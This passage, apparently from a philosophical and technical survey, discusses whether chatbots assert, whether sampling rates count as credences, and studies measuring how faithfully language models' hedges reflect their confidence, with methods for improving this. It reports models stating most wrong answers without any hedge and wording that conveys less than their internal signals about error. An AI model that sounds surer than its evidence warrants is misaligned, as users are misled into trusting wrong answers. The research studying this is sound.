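Perhaps a chatbot asserts on somebody's behalf. Philip Nickel gives the example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy a bag of flour. She makes the request, but he is responsible for it. Nickel argued in 2013 that responsibility for what machines say likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

Williams and Bayne object that there is usually no such person. When a general-purpose chatbot tells a user when a bridge was built, nobody at the company that made the chatbot has considered or endorsed that date. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a more convincing case, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues, but few conversations with chatbots have that kind of backing.

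Butlin and Viebahn raise another difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of proxy. A proxy who reads out a script is only a conduit for someone else's assertion. One with more freedom, such as a spokesperson, makes assertions about what the other person thinks, and so needs the ordinary capacities of an asserter and is open to sanction. If chatbots are conduits, the proposal leaves out most of what makes them seem like speakers, and if they are spokespeople, it doesn't avoid the original problem of whether they have those capacities and can be sanctioned.

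Still, the proposal matters for the choice between the five answers. Suppose a county archive puts a chatbot on its website and promises to stand behind what the chatbot says. "The bridge opened in 1874" can then be the archive's assertion, and a user who relies on a wrong date knows to complain to the archive. "I am 60% confident the bridge opened in 1874" works less well. If "I" refers to the archive, the sentence is probably false, because the staff may never have thought about the bridge. If "I" refers to the chatbot, the archive is vouching for a claim about a program's state of mind. "Perhaps the bridge opened in 1874" avoids the problem, because an archive can treat a date as possible without having any particular degree of confidence in it.

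*Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* poses a dilemma for cases where no organisation has made such a promise: either these machines don't speak at all, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

### Halfway to asserting

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, accepts that chatbots don't speak. He holds that their outputs are literally meaningless, but that users treat them as meaningful in a game of make-believe and can still learn about the world by doing so. Williams and Bayne reply that this view makes a chatbot the same kind of thing as a pocket calculator, though a better prop for make-believe.

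Williams and Bayne think that chatbots are proto-asserters, meaning that they have only some of the features of asserters, or have them only in part. They compare chatbots to a toddler who is asked "What did you do today?" and answers "Zoo!" It isn't clear that this is an assertion, since the child may have only a confused idea of what a zoo is, a poor grasp of what the listener knows, and little sense of the norms. But the child isn't merely making noise either. Williams and Bayne think the objections to chatbot assertion show that chatbots, too, have the relevant capacities in part. For example, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns of activity inside two models that tracked whether statements were true. When they shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. These states are somewhat like beliefs, whether or not they count as beliefs.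 By contrast, models' ability to reason about what other people think is brittle at best.

Green and Michel deny that speech acts come in degrees, since one either promises or doesn't. Williams and Bayne reply that children must acquire the capacity for speech acts gradually. This is convincing about the capacity, but it is less helpful to a hearer who has to decide whether to hold a speaker to a promised date. On van Elswyk's account of testimony, someone who repeats a flat statement can refer critics to the original speaker. It is hard to see what that would achieve if the original speaker were only a proto-asserter.

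The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes normative accounts of assertion, which make norms essential to it, from descriptive ones. Descriptive accounts give less reason to require that someone be able to punish the speaker. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues, without choosing between accounts, that models' utterances fit different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, and that this is why people feel both that models can assert and that they can't.

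### Is six in ten a credence of 0.6?

When a model gives the same answer in six of ten conversations, as with 1874, researchers often say that it is about 60% confident. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask what this means and whether it is true.

They think researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. On this reading, a model's credence is the same kind of mental state as a person's, one that helps to explain behaviour. Researchers attribute credences about films and capital cities, not only about text, so a credence can't just be shorthand for the probability of the next word. Researchers also want more than useful numbers. They say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and they recognise that a model could produce well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

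It is unclear whether language models have credences. A model's own reports of confidence are weak evidence, because it learned from people who talk about how confident they are. Keeling and Street think a more promising argument is that credences would best explain some of what models can do, such as navigating a simulated space. Researchers can also use a model's internal activity as it processes a statement to predict, better than chance, whether the statement is true. This shows that the activity carries information about truth, but not that the model believes anything, let alone that it has degrees of belief. Keeling and Street conclude that credences in models are plausible but unproven.

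Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may not work. The simplest way is to ask for a number, but the model generates that number by random draws, like everything else it writes, so a conversation that produced "60%" might have produced "80%". This variation alone doesn't rule out the method, because people's reports of their confidence vary too. Researchers can ask many times and see where the numbers cluster, but that makes the method a version of counting repeated answers.

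Counts depend on the settings. The model computes a score $x_k$ for each possible next fragment, and the program turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Low temperatures exaggerate the differences between fragments and high ones flatten them. Another common setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely fragments whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. The fragment probabilities from the bridge example give these long-run rates:

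| Setting | 1874 | 1847 | 1784 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Temperature 2 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| Temperature 1, top-p threshold 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row, so at most one row can give its credences. Keeling and Street suggest sampling at temperature 1, the value typically used in training, with no top-p restriction. That removes the distortion, but they point out that we would still need a reason to think the undistorted rates reflect credences.

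According to a rival explanation in the forum post *How do LLMs give truthful answers?*, a model that answers without first reasoning in writing typically doesn't weigh the evidence. Its answer derives from human answers in its training text that fit the context and resemble reliable sources. Suppose one careless guidebook gave the date 1874 and five websites copied it. The model might favour 1874 because it appeared six times, whereas a person who knew about the copying would count only one source.

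### Measuring assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose to define a model's credence by how readily it says yes. They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of every reply that simply assents, such as "yes", "sure" or "indeed". Call the total $as(p)$. Do the same for replies that dissent, and call that total $ds(p)$. The credence is then

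$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Suppose we ask the model whether the bridge opened in 1874, and it gives a probability of 0.42 to assent, 0.18 to dissent, and 0.40 to other replies, such as "perhaps" or a refusal. Its credence is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.18) = 0.7. This needn't match the 0.6 from the repeated samples, because "When did it open?" and "Did it open in 1874?" are different prompts. Keeling and Street note that even two wordings of the same yes-or-no question can produce different probabilities, and it is not clear why one wording should count as the right one.

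They also consider the same ratio and reject it. The rationale for counting only "yes" and "no" is that they express attitudes to the claim, while a stray word such as "triangle" doesn't. But "perhaps" and "probably" express attitudes too, so leaving them out is arbitrary. Including them is also a problem, because nobody knows how to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one degree of confidence.

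Hofweber and colleagues leave out replies such as "I am sure that p" because they want to ask whether the strength of a model's wording matches its credence. If the wording helped determine the credence, the two would match partly by definition. The same reasoning would exclude "perhaps". This is a good reason for researchers testing hedges, but it can produce strange results. A model that replied "perhaps" 99% of the time, "yes" 0.7% and "no" 0.3% would also have a credence of 0.7. If "perhaps" is neither assent nor dissent, as Incurvati and Schlöder hold, then the ratio leaves out nearly everything this model would say about the bridge.

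The definition doesn't guarantee coherent credences either. A model might have a credence of 0.7 that the bridge opened in 1874 and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it didn't. Hofweber and colleagues treat this as a failure of rationality and support this view with an argument from James Joyce. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). If the bridge opened in 1874, the model's score is 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34, and if it didn't, the score is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 and 0.72, which is more accurate in both cases. So a system that aims at truth has a reason to avoid the incoherent pair.

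But not every model aims at truth. It isn't a mistake to imagine you are a head chef when you aren't, but it is a mistake to believe it, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a pre-trained model's internal states are supposed only to help predict text, so they aren't beliefs even if they represent the world. Fine-tuning for truthfulness can change what those states are for, much as Butlin and Viebahn think it can give outputs a descriptive function. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge the worry that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They also limit their definition to what a model's answers reveal, so it would fail for a model that lies.

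On this evidence, six in ten is therefore the rate at which the model gives that answer at a particular setting, not a credence of 0.6. The case for calling it a credence would be stronger if the different measures agreed, if the rate changed sensibly when the model read new evidence, and if it helped explain what the model did next, such as whether it searched for the date. Users can still rely on the rate if it is calibrated, whether or not the model believes anything.

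A credence report also has to depend on the credence it reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* provides some evidence that models' reports can depend on their internal states. In its experiments, researchers insert the representation of a known concept into a model's internal activity and then ask the model about its state. In some conditions, the model detects the concept and names it correctly. But detecting a concept is quite different from measuring one's confidence in a date.

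### Moore's paradox as a test

One way to test whether models understand what asserting requires is to give them sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Zheng, Cao and colleagues did this with 12 models in October 2026 (*Assertion and Belief*, 2026). Eleven were models with publicly available weights from the Qwen, K2 and Gemma families, and the other was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They put each of 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", into three sentences, which ended "but I don't believe that", "but that's okay" and "but it isn't". For each sentence, they told the models that a woman called Robin had sincerely said it, and asked whether it made sense.

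Overall, the models accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often, the Moorean sentences less often and the outright contradictions least often. People rank them in the same order. Rewording the Moorean sentences generally didn't make the models accept them more, so the models weren't just recognising a familiar string of words.

Zheng and colleagues then changed the speech act by having a teacher ask Robin to read aloud a line from a worksheet and add a comment. She reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that", which is sensible because reading a line aloud doesn't commit her to it. Acceptance of the Moorean sentence rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of the "that's okay" sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. In another control, Robin said "It's my turn, but I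 don't believe that", where the first part wasn't on the worksheet. Acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. For most models, then, acceptance depended on whether Robin was asserting or reading.

The second half of the study asked how the models reach these judgements. In the Rational Speech Act framework, a theory of how people interpret each other, a listener who hears an utterance $u$ works out the speaker's state $s$ by asking how likely a speaker in that state would be to say it:

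$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s)$$

Here $P(s)$ is how likely state $s$ was beforehand, and $S(u \mid s)$ is how likely a speaker in that state is to say $u$. Zheng and colleagues obtained the two sides of the equation separately. They described 12 states that Robin might be in and had each model rate how likely she was to say each of four sentences. Then they gave the model a sentence and had it rate how likely each state was.

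The two sets of ratings were often inconsistent. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe and wouldn't say "It is safe, but I don't believe that". Yet when asked to explain why she had said exactly that, many of the same models gave this state, evidence without belief, as a possible explanation. Only four of the 24 combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent across all 12 states. Reasoning made such inconsistencies more common in every model family. In their written reasoning, the Qwen models and Haiku named Moore more than 89% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences rather than a requirement on speakers.

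That conclusion is reasonable, but people may show some of the same mismatch. A listener who hears an odd sentence looks for the least strange explanation, even if that explanation would rarely lead anyone to say the sentence. Every question was also about Robin, and a model's "speaker" in the study is its prediction of what she would say. The results therefore concern models' understanding of assertion, and only indirectly whether models themselves assert. They do weaken one of Williams and Bayne's arguments, that chatbots probably encode the norms because they mostly behave as the norms require.

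In most families, the predictions fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what your evidence justifies". Mandelkern and Dorst also think that speakers should say what they believe, but this result is not clear support for their view. The comparison didn't include the knowledge norm or vary how strongly Robin believed anything, so it can't show whether the belief that assertion requires is weak.

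### Does "perhaps" ask less of a model?

If models have no credences, "I am 60% confident it opened in 1874" is untrue whenever a model says it, however well calibrated the model's numbers are. "Perhaps it opened in 1874" doesn't describe the speaker, so the lack of a credence can't make it false. It also doesn't require the speaker to believe that it opened in 1874. "Perhaps it opened in 1874, but I don't believe it did" is fine, while "It opened in 1874, but I don't believe it did" is an example of Moore's paradox. The essential effect of the "perhaps" sentence is to keep "It didn't open in 1874" out of the common ground, and anyone can observe this in the conversation.

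Some of what the act requires of a speaker is also observable. If a model says of a bridge, "Perhaps it opened in 1874", it shouldn't later say that the bridge didn't open that year unless it withdraws the first remark. If the user produces a photograph of the bridge dated 1860, the model should withdraw the suggestion of 1874. Developers can train a model to do these things and check whether it does without first deciding whether it has a mind.

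The strongest objection is that having the effect of a weak assertion isn't the same as making one. If rust ate away part of the plaque on the bridge, leaving "18_4", a visitor who was about to conclude that the bridge didn't open in 1874 might hold back. The plaque would have kept the denial out of the common ground, but rust doesn't weakly assert anything. To count as a speaker, a model would have to participate in the conversation, and so be able to accept claims jointly with the user. If it can't accept anything, it and the user have no common ground to keep the denial out of. Butlin and Viebahn's second requirement also seems to apply, since weak assertion has its own norms and a chatbot has no more to lose by breaking them than by breaking the norms of flat assertion.

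A reductionist would add that "perhaps" expresses a credence even if it doesn't report one, much as "Ouch!" expresses pain. When a doll says "Ouch!", it isn't saying anything false, but it isn't expressing pain either. On this view, a model without credences can produce the word "perhaps" but can't use it sincerely.

These objections show that weak assertion requires something of the speaker, but not that it requires as much as a credence report. A report is itself an assertion, so whatever stops a model from participating in a conversation would also stop it from reporting a credence, and the report requires an inner state of the right degree as well. Only the reductionist's objection makes this difference smaller, and some difference remains, since a speaker who says "perhaps" would need some credence but not one of exactly 0.6. The difference is clearest where an organisation takes responsibility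 for the answers. The archive can say "perhaps" on its own behalf, and if it wants to give a number, it can assert "Our system gave 1874 in six attempts out of ten", which its staff can check.

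## Experiments on models' hedges

If a model gives the same answer in six of ten attempts, anyone with access to it can compare that rate with how firmly the model words the answer, whether or not the rate amounts to a credence. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) turned this comparison into a measure in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, and many later experiments on models' hedges use a version of it. The measure requires two numbers for each claim in an answer.

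One is the model's intrinsic confidence in the claim, conf(A), which comes from repeated sampling and is 0.6 for "1874" in the bridge example. The other is decisiveness, or how sure the answer sounds. For a claim $A$ in a response $R$ to a question $Q$, it is the probability that a reader would give to $A$ on the strength of the response alone:

$$\text{dec}(A; R, Q) = \Pr[A \text{ is true} \mid R, Q]$$

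A response is faithful if the two numbers match. With $\mathcal{A}(R)$ for the set of claims in the response, the score is one minus the average gap:

$$\text{faithfulness}(R; Q) = 1 - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}(R)|}\sum_{A \in \mathcal{A}(R)} |\text{dec}(A; R, Q) - \text{conf}(A)|$$

A flat "It opened in 1874" has a decisiveness of about 1. The gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the answer scores 0.6. If "I think" brought the decisiveness down to 0.6, the score would rise to 1. Hedging too much can lower the score just as much as hedging too little: "There's a slim chance it opened in 1874", with a decisiveness of 0.2, also leaves a gap of 0.4. The score doesn't depend on the real opening date.

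Averaging over claims can hide an overconfident one. Suppose the model answers "The bridge crosses a river and opened in 1874", and every sample agrees about the river. The gaps for the two claims are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the answer scores 0.8 even though the date is as overconfident as before.

Researchers can't show thousands of answers to readers, so a second language model, the judge, picks out the claims, scores their decisiveness and checks which samples contradict them. How closely its scores match people's depends heavily on its instructions. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) added hedges such as "I think" to 300 answers and compared judges' scores with the average ratings that people had given those hedges in a survey. Scores from their set-up had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Scores from the 2024 set-up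 had a correlation of only 0.21, although Yona and colleagues had found general agreement with the same survey when they checked it themselves. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) later reached 0.88 on short answers with a newer judge. The older scores are therefore less trustworthy than the newer ones.

### What a score of 0.7 is worth

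If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness over many questions equals its average confidence, so a well-informed model could score 0.9 without hedging at all. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the ten results to get conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges has a faithfulness of nearly 0 in the lowest band and nearly 1 in the highest, so its cMFG is 0.5.

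In their 2026 paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues write that state-of-the-art models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. They also write that 0.5 is the score of a model whose wording is independent of its confidence, and conclude that the two are only weakly aligned. Other evidence supports the conclusion, but the score can't support it alone, because a model whose wording ignores its confidence can do much better than 0.5. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the score is

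$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

Some such policies, with the scores they would get:

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always flat (decisiveness 1) | 0.50 |
| Flat or dismissive (1 or 0), by a coin toss | 0.50 |
| Always with a light hedge (0.8) | 0.66 |
| At a random level, drawn evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Always with a middling hedge (0.5) | 0.75 |

A model that put the same moderate hedge on every answer would score above 0.7, even though its hedges would be useless. So a prompt that raises a model's score from 0.5 to 0.7 may have made it hedge the answers it is less confident in, or may just have made it hedge more. We have to check separately whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

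Yona and colleagues did check this in 2024. They tested five models from Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT families on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary instruction to answer, the models never expressed any uncertainty and scored 0.52 to 0.57. When the instruction also told them to hedge if they were uncertain, the best model, Gemini Ultra, reached 0.70 on questions about obscure subjects but only 0.59 on questions that people had typed into a search engine. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence was weak, because the models hedged answers they gave consistently and flatly stated others that they didn't. Another instruction told them to give a coarser answer when unsure, such as a century instead of a year, and this left the scores at 0.51 to 0.54. ("I don't know" drops out of the calculation altogether, since it makes no claim about the bridge that a judge could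 score.)

In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-4 model assess political statements that professional fact-checkers had already labelled, then asked people to rate how assertive its explanations sounded. These ratings correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty.

*MetaFaith* is the broadest of these early studies, with 16 models and ten datasets. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without an instruction to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several prompts for each dataset. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was close to zero, between −0.22 and 0.23.

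Some scores in that study look too low to be possible. Even a model that sounded certain whenever its confidence was below one half and dismissive whenever it was above would score about 0.25 if all ten bands contained answers. Yet Liu and colleagues report 0.00 for two models on one dataset, and 0.10 to 0.29 for models combined with two methods that calibrate confidence against correctness. They conclude that such methods harm faithfulness. Gani and colleagues point out that bands can be empty, and that the score then depends on how researchers handle the empty ones. Counting them as zero would explain the low scores. If Liu and colleagues did this, the harm they report may be partly an artefact.

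### Wrong answers without a hedge

Most of these experiments told the model to hedge, which users seldom do. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied what models do without that instruction. They asked five models with publicly available weights 142 factual questions, requesting only accurate and concise answers. They also asked an underspecified version of each question; for example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

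The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, so a user who double-checked only the hedged answers would have missed those errors. The share ranged from 61% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The figure, however, depends on a narrow definition of a hedge. The raters counted "I think" and "might" but put "likely" and "generally" in a middle category with plain statements. A wrong answer such as "It was most likely the Sioux" would therefore be among the 75.3%. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The two raters also found the categories hard to apply. Their agreement on wording was mediocre at first and became perfect only after they reread the definitions and rescored the wording of every answer.

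Hedges carried some information about correctness. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. Sadi and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones. If one wrong answer and one right answer are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the wrong one is more hedged, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 if the wording is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every wrong answer is more hedged than every right one.

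With only two categories, hedged and unhedged, the sum goes like this:

- Only the wrong answer has a hedge: 0.247 × 0.889 ≈ 0.22, a win.
- Only the right answer has a hedge: 0.753 × 0.111 ≈ 0.08, a loss.
- Both have one or neither does: about 0.70, a tie.

The total is 0.22 + 0.70/2 = 0.57. With all three of the raters' categories, the result was 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Yona and colleagues report that confidence scores extracted from models mostly reach 0.70 to 0.85 on the same measure for realistic factual questions. The comparison is loose because the questions and models differ, but it suggests that models have usable information about their own errors that their wording doesn't convey.

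When questions were underspecified, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time, which is the right response. Otherwise they guessed, and the error rate among their answers rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0%. They hedged 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, but the difference could easily be chance. Only 5.7% of the answers to underspecified questions mentioned the missing context or said what the model had assumed. Asked when the bridge that opened to carts in 1847 and to trains in 1874 was opened, a model that behaved this way would nearly always either ask which opening the user meant or pick one without saying so.

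### Does "likely" mean anything stable?

A model's hedges could still be informative if it used them consistently but differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* that a model might consistently use "perhaps" when its own confidence is high. A reader who knew this could infer the model's confidence from the word.

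To find out, they define the marker internal confidence of a hedge as a model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences where it uses that hedge, for a given dataset. Suppose a model writes "likely" in 20 sentences about bridges, and its intrinsic confidence in them averages 0.8. The marker internal confidence of "likely" is then 0.8 for that model on bridges. If the average for medical questions is 0.5, the word doesn't have a stable meaning even in the model's own usage.

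Liu and Cohan tested 13 models on 11 datasets. The models had instructions to use at most one hedge per sentence, and only hedges that appeared at least ten times counted. The absence of a hedge counted as a marker too. Seven measures summarise the results:

| What it measures | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|
| Average error when one predicts confidence from the hedge, on the same kind of question | 0.08 to 0.16 |
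| The same error on a different kind of question | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| Variation in a single hedge's level between datasets, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| Variation between different hedges' levels within a dataset, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Correlation between datasets in how the hedges rank | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| Correlation of a hedge's level with the model's accuracy on the dataset | 0.07 to 0.70 |
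| Correlation of a hedge's level with the model's cMFG on the dataset | −0.66 to 0.68 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows model by model shows that, for 12 of the 13 models, the level of a single hedge varies more across datasets than the levels of different hedges vary within a dataset. A user therefore learns less about a model's confidence from whether it wrote "likely" or "possibly" than from the kind of question it was answering.

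A model can have small errors in the first two rows because all its hedges go with roughly the same confidence, which makes the confidence easy to predict from the hedge but the prediction useless. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges hardly differ from each other, and their ranking changes a good deal between datasets.

Most of the ranking correlations are at least 0.68, but much of this comes from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, kept its ranking. For most of the others, a hedge indicates lower confidence, but the choice between "I think" and "perhaps" indicates little. The sixth row suggests that the levels partly follow how difficult the questions are.

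### Hedges inside a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and users may take second thoughts in those steps as evidence of care. Gani and colleagues scored the faithfulness of each step in seven reasoning and comparable models, using five datasets ranging from olympiad mathematics to legal reasoning.

Repeated sampling is harder for individual reasoning steps, because a model that starts again may take a completely different route. So the researchers kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations agreed with the original step. They also estimated confidence in two other ways, from the probabilities of the text fragments and from the model's internal activity. Their score averages only over the confidence levels the model actually shows, so it isn't directly comparable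 with the scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for ordinary answers.

The three estimates gave different scores for the same text. DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.66 with resampling, 0.78 with fragment probabilities and 0.77 with internal activity. Alibaba's QwQ-32B scored 0.67, 0.76 and 0.73. Some of this difference comes from the choice of scale. The fragment-based method takes a quantity with no upper limit, divides it by eight and caps the result at 1. Dividing by ten would have changed the gaps even though the model stayed the same. Gani and colleagues warn against relying on a single estimate.

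Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions of the same models that had extra training on reasoning. The extra training by itself didn't make the models' wording reflect their confidence more faithfully, although Yona and colleagues had cited earlier work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better. Prompts that help ordinary models also mostly failed to help reasoning models.

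Their results also show that faithfulness can stay almost the same when accuracy drops sharply. DeepSeek-R1-8B got 63% of the olympiad problems right but only 6% of the questions in a difficult set written by experts. Its faithfulness with resampling was 0.66 on the first set and 0.65 on the second. Its average decisiveness was lower on the expert questions, at 0.68 instead of 0.83, and its confidence was slightly lower too. (These averages are for the reasoning steps, and a step can be sound even if the final answer is wrong.) A model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect faithfulness score if it states the mistake without hedging. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such errors honest mistakes, which only more knowledge can fix. This is a serious limitation for users who want a correct answer.

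### Putting a known probability into words

A model may word an uncertain answer badly because its confidence is too high or too low, or because its words don't match its confidence. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) isolated the second problem by giving nine models simulated predictions with the probabilities supplied, like those from a flood forecasting system, and having the models describe them in words.

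Each prediction was a set of 100 probabilities, which the researchers drew from a distribution with two settings. The first was the most likely value, from 0.05 to 0.95. The second worked like the amount of evidence for that value, and raising it made the 100 probabilities cluster more tightly. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". Eric and Madeleine in Moss's example differed only in their uncertainty.

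Cerda-Mardini and colleagues repeated the test in six settings, including cancer prediction, gambling and restaurant recommendations. They checked whether a model's phrases ranked events in the right order of probability, without requiring "likely" to mean any particular percentage. A model lost points if it called one event "likely" and a more probable one "unlikely", or if it never used some of the phrases.

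The models generally chose the same phrase when they saw the same input again, but their choices often didn't follow the order of the numbers. They did much worse on uncertainty than on likelihood, and the setting alone could change their choices. When the prompt gave the two underlying values directly, instead of having the models work them out from the 100 probabilities, the setting mattered less, but the phrases still matched the values poorly. So even a model with perfect access to its own confidence might word it poorly. However, the models had to choose from a list of seven phrases, and they may do better when writing ordinary sentences.

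### Prompts that ask for self-reflection

The easiest way to improve a model's hedges is to change its instructions. Liu and colleagues first tried adding 12 techniques to a simple request to hedge. These included worked examples, a persona, a promised reward and permission to use filler words. The best raised average scores by up to about 0.08, and none worked for every model and dataset.

Liu and colleagues' method, MetaFaith, changes a model's prompt without training the model. A language model follows a master prompt to write instructions that draw on human metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. The instructions may describe a model as good at sensing its own uncertainty. Developers then put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The researchers report improvements in faithfulness of up to 61%.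 In 83% of comparisons, human judges preferred the resulting answers to those from a simple request to hedge.

In later work, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, some of the same researchers say that these prompts make models less accurate and work only as well as the model follows instructions (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026). Liu and Cohan tried a metacognitive prompt on four models and found that it brought the hedges' confidence levels closer together. In Llama 3.1 8B, the variation between hedges fell from 0.29 to 0.13. With such a prompt, a human-like judge can therefore rate a model's answers as more faithful even though the model's individual hedges distinguish less between levels of confidence.

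### Fine-tuning on hedged examples

Developers can also train the model on answers that already contain suitable hedges. Eikema and colleagues did this in 2025 with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Like the other studies, they measured the model's confidence by the consistency of its answers, without using an answer key. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues report that the method made the model's hedges match its confidence more closely. According to Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, its simple sentence templates made the answers repetitive and unnatural and limited how far the improvement carried over to new tasks.

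Any method of this kind has a further problem, which Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. The right hedge for an example depends on the model's confidence, which changes during training while the examples stay the same. If an example reads "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1874" and the model has since learned the date, the example trains it to express too much doubt. Developers would have to keep measuring the model's confidence and updating the examples.

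### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Reinforcement learning is better suited to a target that changes during training, because the model keeps producing new answers and is rewarded for the good ones. In the method of Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, the model writes several answers to each question and gives every sentence a confidence number. The reward is highest when these numbers match the model's intrinsic confidence. It also depends on whether the answers are correct, how well the numbers predict correctness, and the format.

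The new element is a second judgement. The model also predicts how many of its numbers will turn out to be faithful. If $F_{\text{actual}}$ is the share of sentences whose number is close enough to the intrinsic confidence, and $F_{\text{pred}}$ is the model's prediction of that share, then the quality of the prediction is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{actual}})^2$$

Suppose four of the five sentences in an answer about the bridge give numbers that are close enough, so $F_{\text{actual}}$ is 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 gives $Z$ = 0.99, and a prediction of 0.3 gives $Z$ = 0.75. If the answer's faithfulness reward is above the group average, the program multiplies the difference by $1 + Z$, so the better prediction gives the answer about 14% more credit for faithfulness. The program doesn't scale the score of an answer at or below the average, because scaling would increase any shortfall,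 most of all when the model had correctly predicted that it had done badly.

In this stage, the model learns to attach a confidence number to each sentence. In a second stage, another language model rewrites the answer with hedges. It receives the original text, a choice of hedges for each sentence's number, and details such as the intended audience. For example, "It opened in 1874", with a confidence of 0.6, might become "It probably opened in 1874". Developers can therefore change the style of hedging without repeating the expensive training.

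Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on ten tasks. They report that the metacognitive feedback improved results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the models remained as accurate as before. Human judges preferred the rewritten answers to those of the strongest rival method 96% of the time on average, for qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. This seems the most promising of the four approaches, since it avoids the main drawbacks of the other two that work from a model's own confidence. But the first model still hasn't learned to hedge, and its faithful wording depends on a second model and a table drawn up by someone else.

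### Rewriting from a lexicon of hedges

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) also had a second model do the rewriting, but they left the first model unchanged and used a different signal. They first built a lexicon of hedges. Several language models rated how confident a sentence sounded with each hedge, which gave every hedge an average confidence level and a measure of how much the models agreed.

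Suppose a model says flatly, "It opened in 1874", and the judges give the answer 0.95 for how confident it sounds. On a set of practice questions, answers that sounded this confident were right only 60% of the time. A simple curve fitted to those questions therefore lowers 0.95 to 0.6. The program looks up the hedges nearest to 0.6 in the lexicon, and an editing model works one into the sentence. Apart from the lexicon, the method trains only the curve, which has two adjustable numbers.

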